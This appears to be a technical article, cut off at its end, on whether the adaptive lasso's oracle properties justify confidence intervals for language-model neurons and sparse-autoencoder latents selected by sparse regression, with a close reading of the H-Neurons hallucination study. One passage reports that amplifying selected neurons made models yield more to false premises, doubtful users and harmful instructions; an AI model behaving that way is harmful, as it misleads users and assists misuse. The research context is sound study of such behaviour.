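# Confidence intervals for internal features selected by sparse regression: what the adaptive lasso's oracle properties do and do not justify

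## How internal features are selected by regression, and what an interval for one would claim

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network, such as a large language model, computes its outputs. Much of the work is finding which quantities inside the network are responsible for a particular behaviour, and researchers often use regression to do this. They run the model on a set of examples and record, for each one, a long list of *internal features* (quantities read from inside the model) and a *behaviour score* (the number or label they want to explain, such as whether an answer was false). They then regress the score on the features, with a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to exactly zero, and keep the features with nonzero coefficients.

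After selecting features, researchers often want to estimate how much each one matters, and with what margin of error. A variant of the lasso called the adaptive lasso has a theorem that seems to justify reporting these estimates. Under the theorem's conditions, the probability that the method picks exactly the right variables tends to one as the sample grows, and its coefficient estimates are as accurate, in the limit, as if the right variables had been known in advance. Statisticians call these the *oracle properties*. However, the proof assumes a fixed number of variables and a growing sample, while interpretability data tend to have far more variables than examples. Whether the theorem extends to such data is easier to judge after specifying what researchers regress on what, and which number an interval around a coefficient is supposed to contain.

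### Neurons and SAE latents

Each layer of a typical language model contains a feed-forward network, which computes several thousand intermediate numbers, multiplies each by its own fixed vector, and adds up the results. Each intermediate number is the activation of one *neuron*. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) used all 348,160 as candidates in a single regression.

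Neurons make awkward units of explanation, because many of them are active on several unrelated kinds of text. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked from the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, with each feature occupying a direction in the space of activations and the directions overlapping. To recover the directions they trained a second, much simpler network called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). From an activation vector $x$ it computes

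$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top} c,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to minimise $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$, so that $\hat x$ stays close to $x$ while most entries of $c$ are zero on any given input. The rows of $M$ form a dictionary of directions, and each coordinate of $c$ is one *SAE latent*. One latent that Cunningham and colleagues examined was active almost only on apostrophes, and when they removed it from the model's activations, the main result was a lower score for a following "s".

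A neuron's activation or an SAE latent can be a column in a regression. Below, $n$ is the number of examples, $p$ is the number of candidate features, and $s$ is the number of candidates with a nonzero true coefficient.

### The lasso and its exact zeros

Write $x_{ij}$ for the value of feature $j$ on example $i$ and $y_i$ for the behaviour score, and suppose that each feature has mean zero and variance one. The *lasso*, which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced, chooses the coefficients that minimise

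$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - \sum_{j=1}^{p} x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} |\beta_j| .$$

The first term is prediction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. (Tibshirani instead put a cap on the sum of absolute coefficients, which is equivalent.) When the behaviour score is a yes-or-no label, researchers replace the squared error with the negative log-likelihood of a logistic regression, and a coefficient becomes a change in the log-odds of "yes".

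The exact zeros are easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated. If $b_j$ is the ordinary least-squares coefficient of feature $j$, the lasso coefficient is then

$$\hat\beta_j = \mathrm{sign}(b_j)\,\max(|b_j| - \lambda,\ 0).$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, least-squares coefficients of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1 become 0.7, 0.1 and 0. Moving a coefficient from zero by a tiny amount $\delta$ toward its least-squares value $b_j$ reduces prediction error by about $|b_j|\delta$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda\delta$, so the move lowers the total only if $|b_j|$ exceeds $\lambda$. Ridge regression, an older method, penalizes squared coefficients. The same move then adds a penalty of order $\delta^2$, which is negligible compared with the reduction in prediction error, so practically every feature gets a small nonzero coefficient and ridge does not select features.

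Much the same rule holds when features are correlated, except that it applies to a feature's correlation with what the other selected features leave unexplained. So if two features are near-duplicates, the regression often selects only one, because that one leaves too little for the other to explain.

It is hard to attach a margin of error to a lasso estimate. The lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps (0.9 became 0.7), so an interval centred on the estimate is shifted toward zero. Tibshirani also pointed out that an accurate standard error is hard to get because the estimate is a non-smooth function of the data, and that an approximate formula gives every dropped variable a variance of zero. He used the bootstrap instead, refitting the model on resampled data. In his example, a study of prostate cancer patients, the lasso kept three of eight predictors, and the 90% bootstrap interval for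 one of the three still contained zero. He held the penalty fixed for those intervals. When he chose it afresh in each resample, the standard errors grew because the choice of penalty added variation.

### The H-Neurons study

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua University, is a much-followed application. It looked for neurons associated with hallucination, meaning plausible-sounding but false answers, in six open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters.

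They began with TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions. For each question they sampled ten answers from the model and kept the question only if all ten were right or all ten were wrong, not counting refusals as wrong. This left 1,000 consistently correct and 1,000 consistently incorrect examples. The filter removes a good deal of noise, but it also narrows the behaviour score because the regression excludes questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

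Next they computed a contribution score for every neuron at every token. If $h_t$ is the output of the feed-forward network at token $t$, and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part of that output due to neuron $j$ alone, the score is

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\|h_t^{(j)}\|_2}{\|h_t\|_2}.$$

A neuron gets a high score when its own vector is long compared with the layer's whole output, whichever way it points. Another language model, GPT-4o, marked the tokens that carried the factual answer ("Paris", as opposed to "The answer is"). Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens, so every response supplied two rows of data. They gave the label 1 to answer-token rows from wrong responses and 0 to everything else, which steers the classifier away from neurons that are merely busy whenever the model states a fact. (The label formula printed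 in the paper has right and wrong responses the other way round, but only this assignment fits the written description and the use they make of positive weights.)

The result is roughly 4,000 rows. For Gemma 3 4B there are 348,160 columns, or about 87 candidate features per row. Because the rows come in pairs from the same response, they contain less information than 4,000 independent rows would.

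Gao and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression with the lasso penalty and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. They kept between 0.01 and 0.35 neurons per thousand, which is about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B. To test the selection, they compared a classifier using the H-Neurons with one using an equal number of random neurons, with a single sampled answer per question. The test sets were TriviaQA, NQ-Open (open-domain questions), BioASQ (biomedical questions), and NonExist (questions about things that do not exist, such as a medicine with an invented name). Each cell below gives the percentage of answers classified correctly, first with random neurons and then with H-Neurons.

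| Model | Kept, per thousand | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 61.7 → 78.4 | 56.1 → 71.5 | 59.4 → 75.5 | 80.9 → 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 61.1 → 81.0 | 56.8 → 71.3 | 52.8 → 69.5 | 57.4 → 86.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 62.0 → 76.9 | 59.7 → 70.7 | 56.0 → 71.0 | 56.9 → 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 65.2 → 83.6 | 58.5 → 68.6 | 61.8 → 72.0 | 58.2 → 95.9 |
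| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 56.1 → 70.1 | 53.0 → 63.3 | 52.9 → 66.0 | 50.6 → 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 68.4 → 82.7 | 58.9 → 67.2 | 66.9 → 74.3 | 69.6 → 96.7 |

The H-Neurons scored higher than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons, usually by ten points or more. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B with invented entities, where they scored 43.1 against 50.6, although Gao and colleagues describe the advantage as holding across all models and settings. These results are strong evidence that a few dozen neurons carry a signal about false answers, but much weaker evidence that these particular neurons are special, because random neurons are a weak baseline. Cavus and colleagues re-ran the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and found that detection replicated, but that most of the selected neurons had highly correlated alternatives.

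In the other half of the study, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was answering. They measured how often the model went along with something it should have resisted: a false premise in the question, misleading context, a user's unfounded doubt about a correct answer, or a harmful instruction. Compliance generally rose with the factor, more steeply in the three smaller models (an average slope of 3.03) than in the three larger ones (2.40). There were exceptions. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, the tendency to give in to a doubtful user rose and then fell.

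The choice of penalty matters a lot for anyone who wants to put intervals on the weights. Gao and colleagues searched over a grid of values and took the one that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The selection therefore depended on the outcome of an intervention as well as on the regression data, so a method that corrects an interval for selection by the lasso at a given penalty would correct for a different procedure from the one they ran.

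Gao and colleagues say the linear form makes each weight directly interpretable as the neuron's "marginal contribution" to the log-odds of hallucination. In the equation, a weight is the change in log-odds when one neuron's score rises by one unit and the scores of the other neurons in the model stay fixed. Because the score is a share of the layer's output and any single neuron's share is tiny, one unit is an enormous change. The penalty has also shrunk the weight. Gao and colleagues give no intervals for the weights, but their main conclusions do not need them, because detection and scaling use the set of neurons and depend little on the exact size of each weight.

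### Adaptive weights in interpretability so far

The H-Neurons study used the ordinary lasso, with the same charge on every neuron. The adaptive lasso replaces $\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$ with

$$\lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{|\beta_j|}{|\tilde\beta_j|^{\gamma}},$$

where $\tilde\beta_j$ is a first estimate of the coefficient and $\gamma$ is a positive number. Features that look strong at first get a small charge and so little shrinkage, while features that look weak get a heavy one. The oracle theorem is about this version.

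Other studies that select features by regression have not used the adaptive lasso either. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fits an ordinary lasso from SAE latents to a prediction target, with 32,768 latents per layer and 8,551 sentences. It treats the linear model as a surrogate for a nonlinear computation and does not rely on theorems that require independent noise or a correct linear form, because both hold only approximately in a language model. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) follows up the H-Neurons work with a study of invented references. It combines the lasso penalty with a small ridge penalty, repeats the fit on 20 resamples of the data, and keeps neurons selected in more than 60% of them. This left between 30 and 224 of the 1,769,472 candidate neurons for each part of a reference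 (title, authors and so on). The selection frequency measures how reproducible the choice of a neuron is, but gives no range for how large the neuron's coefficient might be.

No interpretability study seems to have published adaptive-lasso confidence intervals for selected features, so the question of whether the oracle properties justify them is more about a step researchers might be tempted to take than about current practice.

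Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used adaptive weights to train the SAE itself. The penalty in their AEN-SAE (adaptive elastic net SAE) applies to the latents' values for each input, and its weight for a given latent depends on a running average of that latent's activity. The sparse problem here is to reconstruct one activation vector from dictionary directions, with no behaviour score involved. Their result about recovering the correct set, which they prove for an idealised setting, concerns which latents take part in that reconstruction, so it does not support the claim that a regression has found the features behind hallucination. One of their findings is still a reason for caution. On activations from Pythia 70M, a small research model, adaptive weights without an added ridge term often led training to collapse,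 which they attribute to correlation among the features.

### Coverage and the naive interval

*Coverage* is the probability, over repeated samples, that an interval contains the quantity it is meant to contain. A 95% interval procedure ought to have coverage of at least 95%. Here, each repeated sample is a new set of questions given to the same trained model, with new answers too if the researcher samples them at random. Because the model's weights are fixed, its input determines its activations exactly. The "noise" in the regression is then largely whatever a linear formula fails to capture, as Yin and colleagues point out about their own error term.

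The obvious way to get an interval after the lasso is to take the selected features, run an ordinary regression on those alone with the same data, and report

$$\hat\beta_j \pm 1.96 \times \widehat{\mathrm{se}}_j .$$

This is the *naive interval*. The refit removes the shrinkage, but the standard error comes from a theory that assumes the features were chosen before anyone looked at the data. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) explain in *Valid Post-Selection Inference* that selection makes the model itself random and that classical theory ignores this randomness.

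The effect of selection on an interval's coverage depends on the strength of the signal. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulate a simple case in which an analyst has one noisy measurement of each of many candidates, picks the largest, and computes the usual 90% interval for its true value. The interval contained the truth in 0.85% of simulated datasets with no signal in any candidate, 77.9% with a medium signal, and 88.8% with a strong one. The first figure is so low because, when every true value is zero, the interval contains zero only if the largest measurement lies within 1.645 standard deviations of zero. With 100 independent candidates, the probability of that is about $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. A search over 348,160 neurons has many more candidates, so chance alone can produce a larger maximum.

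The 88.8% matters just as much. When the signal is strong, the right candidate is selected in nearly every sample, so the selection is practically fixed and there is almost nothing to correct. The same intuition lies behind using the oracle properties to justify naive intervals. If the adaptive lasso finds the right set with probability close to one, then the refit is practically a regression on a set fixed in advance.

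But average coverage can hide failures for particular selections. In a further simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, one candidate has a true value of 4, all the others have a true value of zero, and the noise has standard deviation 1. The usual 90% interval for the selected candidate covered its target 85.2% of the time. Coverage was 93.6% when the candidate with the real signal was selected and zero when any other was, because a candidate with a true value of zero can be selected only if its measurement is so large that its interval excludes zero. *Unconditional coverage* averages over everything the procedure might select, while *conditional coverage* requires the stated rate separately for each possible selection. A researcher studying one particular neuron would presumably want conditional coverage, because they need to know how far to trust the interval for that neuron.

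### Three numbers that an effect size can mean

Coverage is always coverage *of* something, and "the effect of this feature" can refer to three different numbers.

The *full-model coefficient* is the feature's coefficient when all $p$ candidates are in the regression. The *submodel coefficient* is its coefficient in the best linear prediction from the selected features alone. The *intervention effect* is the change in the behaviour score when someone edits the feature inside the model, for example by setting it to zero.

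Two correlated features are enough to separate the coefficients. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ have mean zero, variance one and correlation $\rho$, and let

$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \varepsilon,$$

with noise $\varepsilon$ unrelated to both. The full-model coefficient of $x_1$ is $\beta_1$. If the selection keeps only $x_1$, its submodel coefficient is the covariance of $x_1$ with $y$, which is

$$\beta_1 + \rho\,\beta_2 .$$

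If $\beta_1 = 0$, $\beta_2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the full-model coefficient of $x_1$ is 0 and its submodel coefficient is 0.8. An interval from 0.75 to 0.85 would be excellent for the submodel coefficient but wrong for the full-model one. If $\beta_1 = -0.5$ instead, the two coefficients have opposite signs, −0.5 in the full model and +0.3 in the submodel. Berk and colleagues write that "a difference in adjustment implies a difference in parameters". In their example, younger people are less likely to buy a high-tech gadget than older people, but more likely to buy it than older people on the same income. Both statements are true because only the second adjusts for income.

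When $p$ exceeds $n$, full-model coefficients are also harder to estimate than submodel coefficients. Infinitely many sets of full-model coefficients fit the $n$ examples equally well, so choosing one requires an extra assumption, normally that only a few coefficients differ from zero. Least squares can estimate a submodel coefficient without that assumption if the selected set is small enough and contains no exact duplicates. However, a submodel coefficient depends on which other features are selected. Each feature belongs to $2^{p-1}$ possible submodels, or 524,288 with just 20 candidates, and can have a different coefficient in each. If a second laboratory draws new questions and selects a slightly different set of neurons, it is estimating a different number, even for a neuron that both laboratories found.

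The intervention effect depends on how the features are wired together, which is not recorded in the regression data. Suppose again that $\beta_1 = 0$, $\beta_2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$. If $x_1$ sits in an early layer and feeds $x_2$, so that $x_2 = 0.8x_1 + \text{noise}$, then raising $x_1$ by one unit raises both $x_2$ and $y$ by 0.8. If instead $x_2$ comes first and $x_1 = 0.8x_2 + \text{noise}$ is a by-product that nothing downstream uses, raising $x_1$ does nothing to $y$. When the noise is normal, the two networks generate data with exactly the same distribution, so observational data alone cannot show which network the researcher has. Every regression gives the same coefficients and intervals for both in the long run, but the intervention effect of $x_1$ equals the submodel coefficient in the first network and the full-model coefficient in the second.

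It isn't obvious which of these numbers a weight in the H-Neurons classifier should estimate. A "marginal contribution" to the log-odds, given the other neurons, sounds like a coefficient from either the full model or a submodel, depending on which other neurons are meant. Yet Gao and colleagues also describe the weights as a measure of each neuron's role in driving the model toward hallucination, which suggests an intervention effect. Their scaling experiment can't show whether the weights measure such effects for individual neurons, because it scaled all the H-Neurons at once and measured compliance on four other benchmarks, whereas the regression concerned false answers to trivia questions. An interval for one neuron's intervention effect would require editing that neuron alone and measuring the same behaviour as the regression. In other work, researchers have found that coefficients and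 the effects of edits can disagree.

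## What the adaptive lasso theorem proves when the number of features is fixed

Fan and Li (2001), in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, introduced the oracle property and proved it for their own penalty, which stops shrinking a coefficient once it is large. They conjectured that the lasso lacks the property, because accurate estimation needs a light lasso penalty, removing irrelevant features needs a heavy one, and the conditions they derived for the two contradict each other. Zou (2006), in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, confirmed the conjecture, found cases in which no choice of penalty makes the ordinary lasso reliably select the right variables, and proposed the adaptive lasso as a remedy.

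### Why the ordinary lasso can select the wrong features

A feature is *relevant* if its true coefficient is nonzero and *null* if its true coefficient is zero. Zou kept the number of features $p$ fixed, let the number of examples $n$ grow, and asked whether some sequence of penalties makes the lasso select exactly the relevant features with probability tending to one. Zou multiplied the lasso criterion of the previous section by $2n$, which leaves the solution unchanged, so the penalty $\lambda_n$ is $2n$ times the $\lambda$ used there. If $\lambda_n$ grows no faster than $\sqrt n$, estimation errors shrink at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$, but the probability of selecting exactly the relevant features stays below a constant less than one. If $\lambda_n$ grows faster than $\sqrt n$, the errors shrink more slowly, and that probability tends to one only if the correlations among the features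 allow it.

To state the restriction on correlations, let $C$ be the matrix that $X^{\top}X/n$ approaches as the sample grows. For standardised features this is their correlation matrix. Write $C_{11}$ for the block of correlations among relevant features and $C_{21}$ for the block between null and relevant ones. Zou proved that the lasso can select consistently only if some vector $s$ of plus and minus ones satisfies

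$$|C_{21}C_{11}^{-1}s| \le 1$$

in every entry. Each row of $C_{21}C_{11}^{-1}$ holds the coefficients from a regression of one null feature on all the relevant ones. So the condition limits how far the relevant features can jointly reproduce a null one: with suitable signs attached, the coefficients must add up to no more than one in absolute value.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, showed that the signs that matter are those of the true coefficients. With those signs and a strict inequality, the condition is almost necessary and sufficient. Their smallest example has two independent relevant features and one null feature,

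$$x_3 = \tfrac23 x_1 + \tfrac23 x_2 + \tfrac13 e ,$$

where $e$ is independent noise. If both true coefficients are positive, the sum is 4/3 and the lasso fails. If they have opposite signs, the sum is 0 and it succeeds.

This happens because the lasso shrinks coefficients. Suppose it has kept only $x_1$ and $x_2$, both with positive coefficients. Shrinkage leaves the residual with a covariance of $\lambda$ with each (in the notation of the previous section), so its covariance with $x_3$ is about $\tfrac23\lambda + \tfrac23\lambda = \tfrac43\lambda$. A feature enters once its covariance with the residual exceeds $\lambda$, so $x_3$ enters too. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help, because this covariance and the threshold both scale with it. Collecting more data doesn't help either. In a simulation by Zhao and Yu with 1,000 examples and true coefficients of 2 and 3, the null feature was the first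 to enter and never left.

They also drew random correlation matrices and counted how many met the condition. When one feature in eight was relevant, all of the matrices with 8 features met it, but only 43.0% of those with 128 features and 19.5% of those with 256 did. When half the features were relevant, 33.8% of the matrices with 8 features met it, and none of the 1,000 with 64 features did. Correlations among activations may not resemble those in random matrices, but the trend is discouraging for searches over thousands of neurons.

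Zou built a four-variable example in which the condition fails for every choice of signs. Three relevant features have coefficients of 5.6 and pairwise correlations of −0.39, and a null feature has a correlation of 0.23 with each of them. Although each of these correlations with the null feature is small, the three relevant features together account for 72% of its variance, with a regression coefficient of 1.05 on each. Three signs always add up to at least one in absolute value, so the total is always at least 1.05 in absolute value. The table gives the share of 100 simulated datasets in which the true set of features appeared anywhere along the path of solutions, from the heaviest penalty to none, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

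| Method | n = 60, σ = 9 | n = 120, σ = 5 | n = 300, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Adaptive lasso, γ = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Adaptive lasso, γ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive lasso, γ = 2 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

This measure is generous, because a researcher would still have to pick the right point on the path. Even so, the lasso missed the true set about half the time, and it did no better as the problem became easier.

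### Weights from a first estimate

The adaptive lasso gives feature $j$ the penalty $\lambda_n\hat w_j|\beta_j|$, where the weight $\hat w_j = 1/|\tilde\beta_j|^{\gamma}$ depends on an initial estimate $\tilde\beta_j$. Zou recommended computing this estimate by ordinary least squares, or by ridge regression if the features are highly correlated. The exponent $\gamma$ determines how strongly the weights favour features with large initial estimates. At $\gamma = 0$ the method is the ordinary lasso, and as $\gamma$ increases it approaches a rule that either leaves a coefficient alone or sets it to zero.

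With uncorrelated features and least-squares coefficients $b_j$ as the initial estimates, the solution (again with the $\lambda$ of the previous section) is

$$\hat\beta_j = \mathrm{sign}(b_j)\,\max\!\Big(|b_j| - \frac{\lambda}{|b_j|^{\gamma}},\ 0\Big).$$

In the previous section, a lasso with its cutoff at 0.2 turned coefficients of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1 into 0.7, 0.1 and 0. An adaptive lasso with the same cutoff gives 0.86, 0.17 and 0 for $\gamma = 1$, and 0.89, 0.21 and 0 for $\gamma = 2$. It barely shrinks the large coefficient, so it avoids most of the shrinkage that led the lasso to select $x_3$ above.

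Researchers can compute the adaptive lasso with ordinary lasso software. They multiply each feature's column by $|\tilde\beta_j|^{\gamma}$, run the lasso, and multiply each resulting coefficient by the same factor. The criterion is also convex, so the algorithm cannot stop at a local minimum that isn't global, as it can with Fan and Li's penalty.

### The theorem and its two penalty conditions

Let $A$ be the set of relevant features, $\hat A_n$ the set that the adaptive lasso selects, $\beta^*$ the vector of true coefficients and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. Zou's main theorem is that if

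$$\frac{\lambda_n}{\sqrt n} \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_n\, n^{(\gamma-1)/2} \to \infty ,$$

then

$$P(\hat A_n = A) \to 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt n\,(\hat\beta_A - \beta^*_A) \to N(0,\ \sigma^2 C_{11}^{-1}) \ \text{in distribution}.$$

The normal distribution on the right is the one the least squares estimates would have if the researcher had regressed on only the relevant features.

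The two conditions limit how heavy and how light the penalty can be. If $\lambda_n = n^c$, they require $(1-\gamma)/2 < c < 1/2$. For $\gamma = 1$, any exponent between 0 and 1/2 works, such as 1/4, and for $\gamma = 2$ even a constant penalty works. The range shrinks to nothing as $\gamma$ falls to zero, which is another way to see why the ordinary lasso has no suitable penalty.

*Adaptive Lasso, Transfer Lasso, and Beyond* (Takada and Fujisawa, 2023) derives the estimates' behaviour outside this range. If the penalty is too light, the estimates still converge at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, but the criterion no longer forces null features to zero in the limit. If $\lambda_n/\sqrt n$ converges to a positive constant, the selection is right but the estimates keep a bias of the same order as their standard errors, so a 95% interval centred on such an estimate would have coverage below 95% even in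 the limit. With an even heavier penalty, the error shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, and an interval of the usual width typically misses its target almost every time.

These are conditions on a sequence of penalties fixed in advance. In practice researchers tend to choose the penalty by cross-validation, which aims at good prediction and is not designed to satisfy either condition. In one of Zou's simulations, with 60 examples, three relevant features with coefficients of 3, 1.5 and 2, and five null features, the cross-validated adaptive lasso found all three relevant features but also kept a median of one null feature, compared with two for the ordinary lasso. So even in this easy problem, at least half of the adaptive lasso's selections included at least one null feature.

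### Why the penalty vanishes for relevant features and explodes for null ones

The proof rescales the problem around the true coefficients. Write $\beta = \beta^* + u/\sqrt n$, so that $u$ measures the estimation error in units of $1/\sqrt n$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the vector of errors. Subtracting the value of the criterion at $u = 0$ leaves

$$u^{\top}\frac{X^{\top}X}{n}u \;-\; 2\,\frac{\varepsilon^{\top}X}{\sqrt n}u \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{\lambda_n}{\sqrt n}\,\hat w_j\,\sqrt n\Big(\Big|\beta^*_j + \frac{u_j}{\sqrt n}\Big| - |\beta^*_j|\Big).$$

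The first two terms come from ordinary least squares and approach $u^{\top}Cu - 2u^{\top}W$, where $W$ is a normal vector with covariance $\sigma^2C$. The adaptive weights appear only in the sum.

For a relevant feature, the initial estimate approaches the nonzero coefficient $\beta^*_j$, so the weight approaches the finite value $1/|\beta^*_j|^{\gamma}$. The factor after the weight approaches $u_j\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta^*_j)$, which is also finite. Since $\lambda_n/\sqrt n$ goes to zero, the penalty on this feature, which is the product of these three factors, also goes to zero.

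For a null feature, the factor after the weight is simply $|u_j|$. The initial estimate is pure estimation error, of size about $1/\sqrt n$, so the weight is about $n^{\gamma/2}$ and keeps growing. The penalty per unit of $|u_j|$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_n}{\sqrt n}\hat w_j = \lambda_n\,n^{(\gamma-1)/2}\cdot\frac{1}{|\sqrt n\,\tilde\beta_j|^{\gamma}} .$$

The last fraction stays away from zero because $\sqrt n\,\tilde\beta_j$ does not grow, and the other factor goes to infinity by assumption. In the limit, any nonzero error on a null feature therefore incurs an infinite penalty, while the relevant features incur none. The limiting problem is least squares on the relevant features, and its solution, $C_{11}^{-1}W_A$, has the normal distribution stated in the theorem.

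This argument gives estimates for null features that are close to zero, but the theorem promises exact zeros. For that, Zou used the fact that a selected feature must satisfy

$$|2x_j^{\top}(y - X\hat\beta)| = \lambda_n\hat w_j .$$

When both sides are divided by $\sqrt n$, the left side behaves like a normal variable, and the right side goes to infinity for a null feature. The probability that they are equal therefore goes to zero.

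The table illustrates this for uncorrelated features, with the features and noise having variance one. It uses $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda_n = n^{1/4}$ and least-squares initial estimates. Shrinkage is measured in standard errors, for a feature whose initial estimate happens to equal its true coefficient.

| n | Shrinkage, true coefficient 1 | Shrinkage, true coefficient 0.1 | Probability of selecting a given null feature |
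|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.0 (set to zero) | 21% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.007% |

Every column moves toward the limit given by the theorem, but slowly. At 10,000 examples, the estimate of a coefficient of 0.1 is still shrunk toward zero by half a standard error, which lowers the coverage of a 95% interval centred on the estimate to about 92%. *Rates of convergence of the Adaptive LASSO estimators to the Oracle distribution* (Chatterjee and Lahiri, 2013) proves that this bias, of order $\lambda_n/(\sqrt n\,|\beta^*_j|^{\gamma})$, can determine how fast the estimate's distribution approaches the normal limit. With $\lambda_n = n^{1/4}$, the gap between the distribution and its limit shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for least squares on the right features.

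### The same result for yes-or-no scores

Zou extended the theorem to generalised linear models, including logistic regression, which the H-Neurons study used. The weights then come from the maximum-likelihood estimate. The two penalty conditions and the claim about selection stay the same, and the limiting covariance becomes $I_{11}^{-1}$, where $I_{11}$ is the block of the Fisher information matrix for the relevant features. In logistic regression the full matrix is

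$$I = E\big[\pi(x)(1-\pi(x))\,xx^{\top}\big],$$

with $\pi(x)$ the probability of a "yes" given the features.

The proof expands the log-likelihood around the true coefficients and then treats the penalty as before. It requires a finite, positive definite information matrix and a bound on the third derivatives of the log-likelihood near those coefficients. The maximum-likelihood estimate must also exist, and it doesn't if some combination of the features perfectly separates the "yes" examples from the "no" examples.

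### From the limit to an interval

The theorem leads to intervals in two ways. One is to refit by least squares on the selected features and report the naive interval. Whenever the selected set is right, this interval is identical to the one the researcher would have computed from a correct list supplied in advance. For any relevant feature, it follows that

$$\big|\,P(\text{naive interval covers}) - P(\text{oracle interval covers})\,\big| \le P(\hat A_n \ne A) ,$$

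and the right side tends to zero. This is the whole argument for using the oracle properties to justify naive intervals, and as a statement about the limit it is valid. It even settles part of the question of what the interval covers. If the linear model is correct and the selected set is exactly the relevant one, the full-model and submodel coefficients coincide. The theorem doesn't address the intervention effect, because two networks with different wiring can produce the same regression data.

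Zou took the other way, with a standard error for the adaptive lasso estimate itself. The formula adapts one that Fan and Li derived for their penalty. Near the current estimate, a quadratic curve approximates the absolute-value penalty, which turns the problem into a ridge regression on the selected features. A ridge estimate is a linear function of $y$, so its covariance is easy to write down. Let $G = X_S^{\top}X_S$ for the selected columns $X_S$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $\tfrac12\lambda_n\hat w_j/|\hat\beta_j|$. Then

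$$\widehat{\mathrm{cov}}(\hat\beta_S) = \sigma^2\,(G + D)^{-1}\,G\,(G + D)^{-1} .$$

The paper prints the entries of $D$ without the ½ that the stated criterion requires, but the difference vanishes in the limit. Statisticians call this a sandwich formula because $G$ sits between two copies of another matrix. If $\sigma^2$ is unknown, the paper suggests using an estimate from the full model, which requires more examples than features. The interval is the coefficient estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

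Zou checked the formula on the same simulated design, with 60 examples, three relevant and five null features, and noise of standard deviation 1. The table compares the actual spread of the estimates over 100 datasets with the average standard error from the formula.

| True coefficient | Actual standard deviation | Average estimated standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.153 | 0.152 |
| 1.5 | 0.167 | 0.154 |
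| 2 | 0.159 | 0.135 |

The formula's value was close for the first coefficient and 15% too low for the third. An error of that size would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 90%, even if the coefficient estimate were unbiased and normal. The "actual" figures come from only 100 datasets and are uncertain by about 7%, so the shortfall may be partly due to chance. But some shortfall is expected, because the formula treats the weights as constants although they come from the same noisy data.

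Every nonzero coefficient in this check is large. The smallest, 1.5, is nine standard deviations from zero, and the others are about 13 and 20 standard deviations away. Signals this strong are almost impossible to miss, so the simulation provides little evidence about intervals for modest effects. Fan and Li had tested their own formula on the same coefficients, so their results have the same limitation. The check also tests standard errors rather than coverage, and an accurate standard error around a biased estimate still gives a poor interval.

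*Penalized variable selection in multi-parameter regression survival modeling* provides some evidence on coverage from a different kind of regression. It applied the adaptive lasso with sandwich standard errors to simulated survival times. At $n = 100$, coverage of the 95% intervals was often more than 10 percentage points too low, because the method shrank the coefficients too much and the standard error formula understated their variability. With 1,000 examples and two tuning parameters, coverage was within 2 points of 95% for most coefficients and within 4 points for two of the smaller ones. We would expect this pattern from a theorem about large samples and fixed coefficients.

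For a feature that the adaptive lasso drops, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval is the single point 0, which contains the true coefficient only if that coefficient is zero. *Beyond the Oracle Property* (2025), a study of the adaptive lasso for economic time series, notes that practitioners who rely on the oracle property typically want intervals only for nonzero estimates and assume that the other coefficients are zero. The theorem supports that practice only in the large-sample limit, where the method no longer drops relevant features.

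### What the theorem assumes

For the linear version, the assumptions are these:

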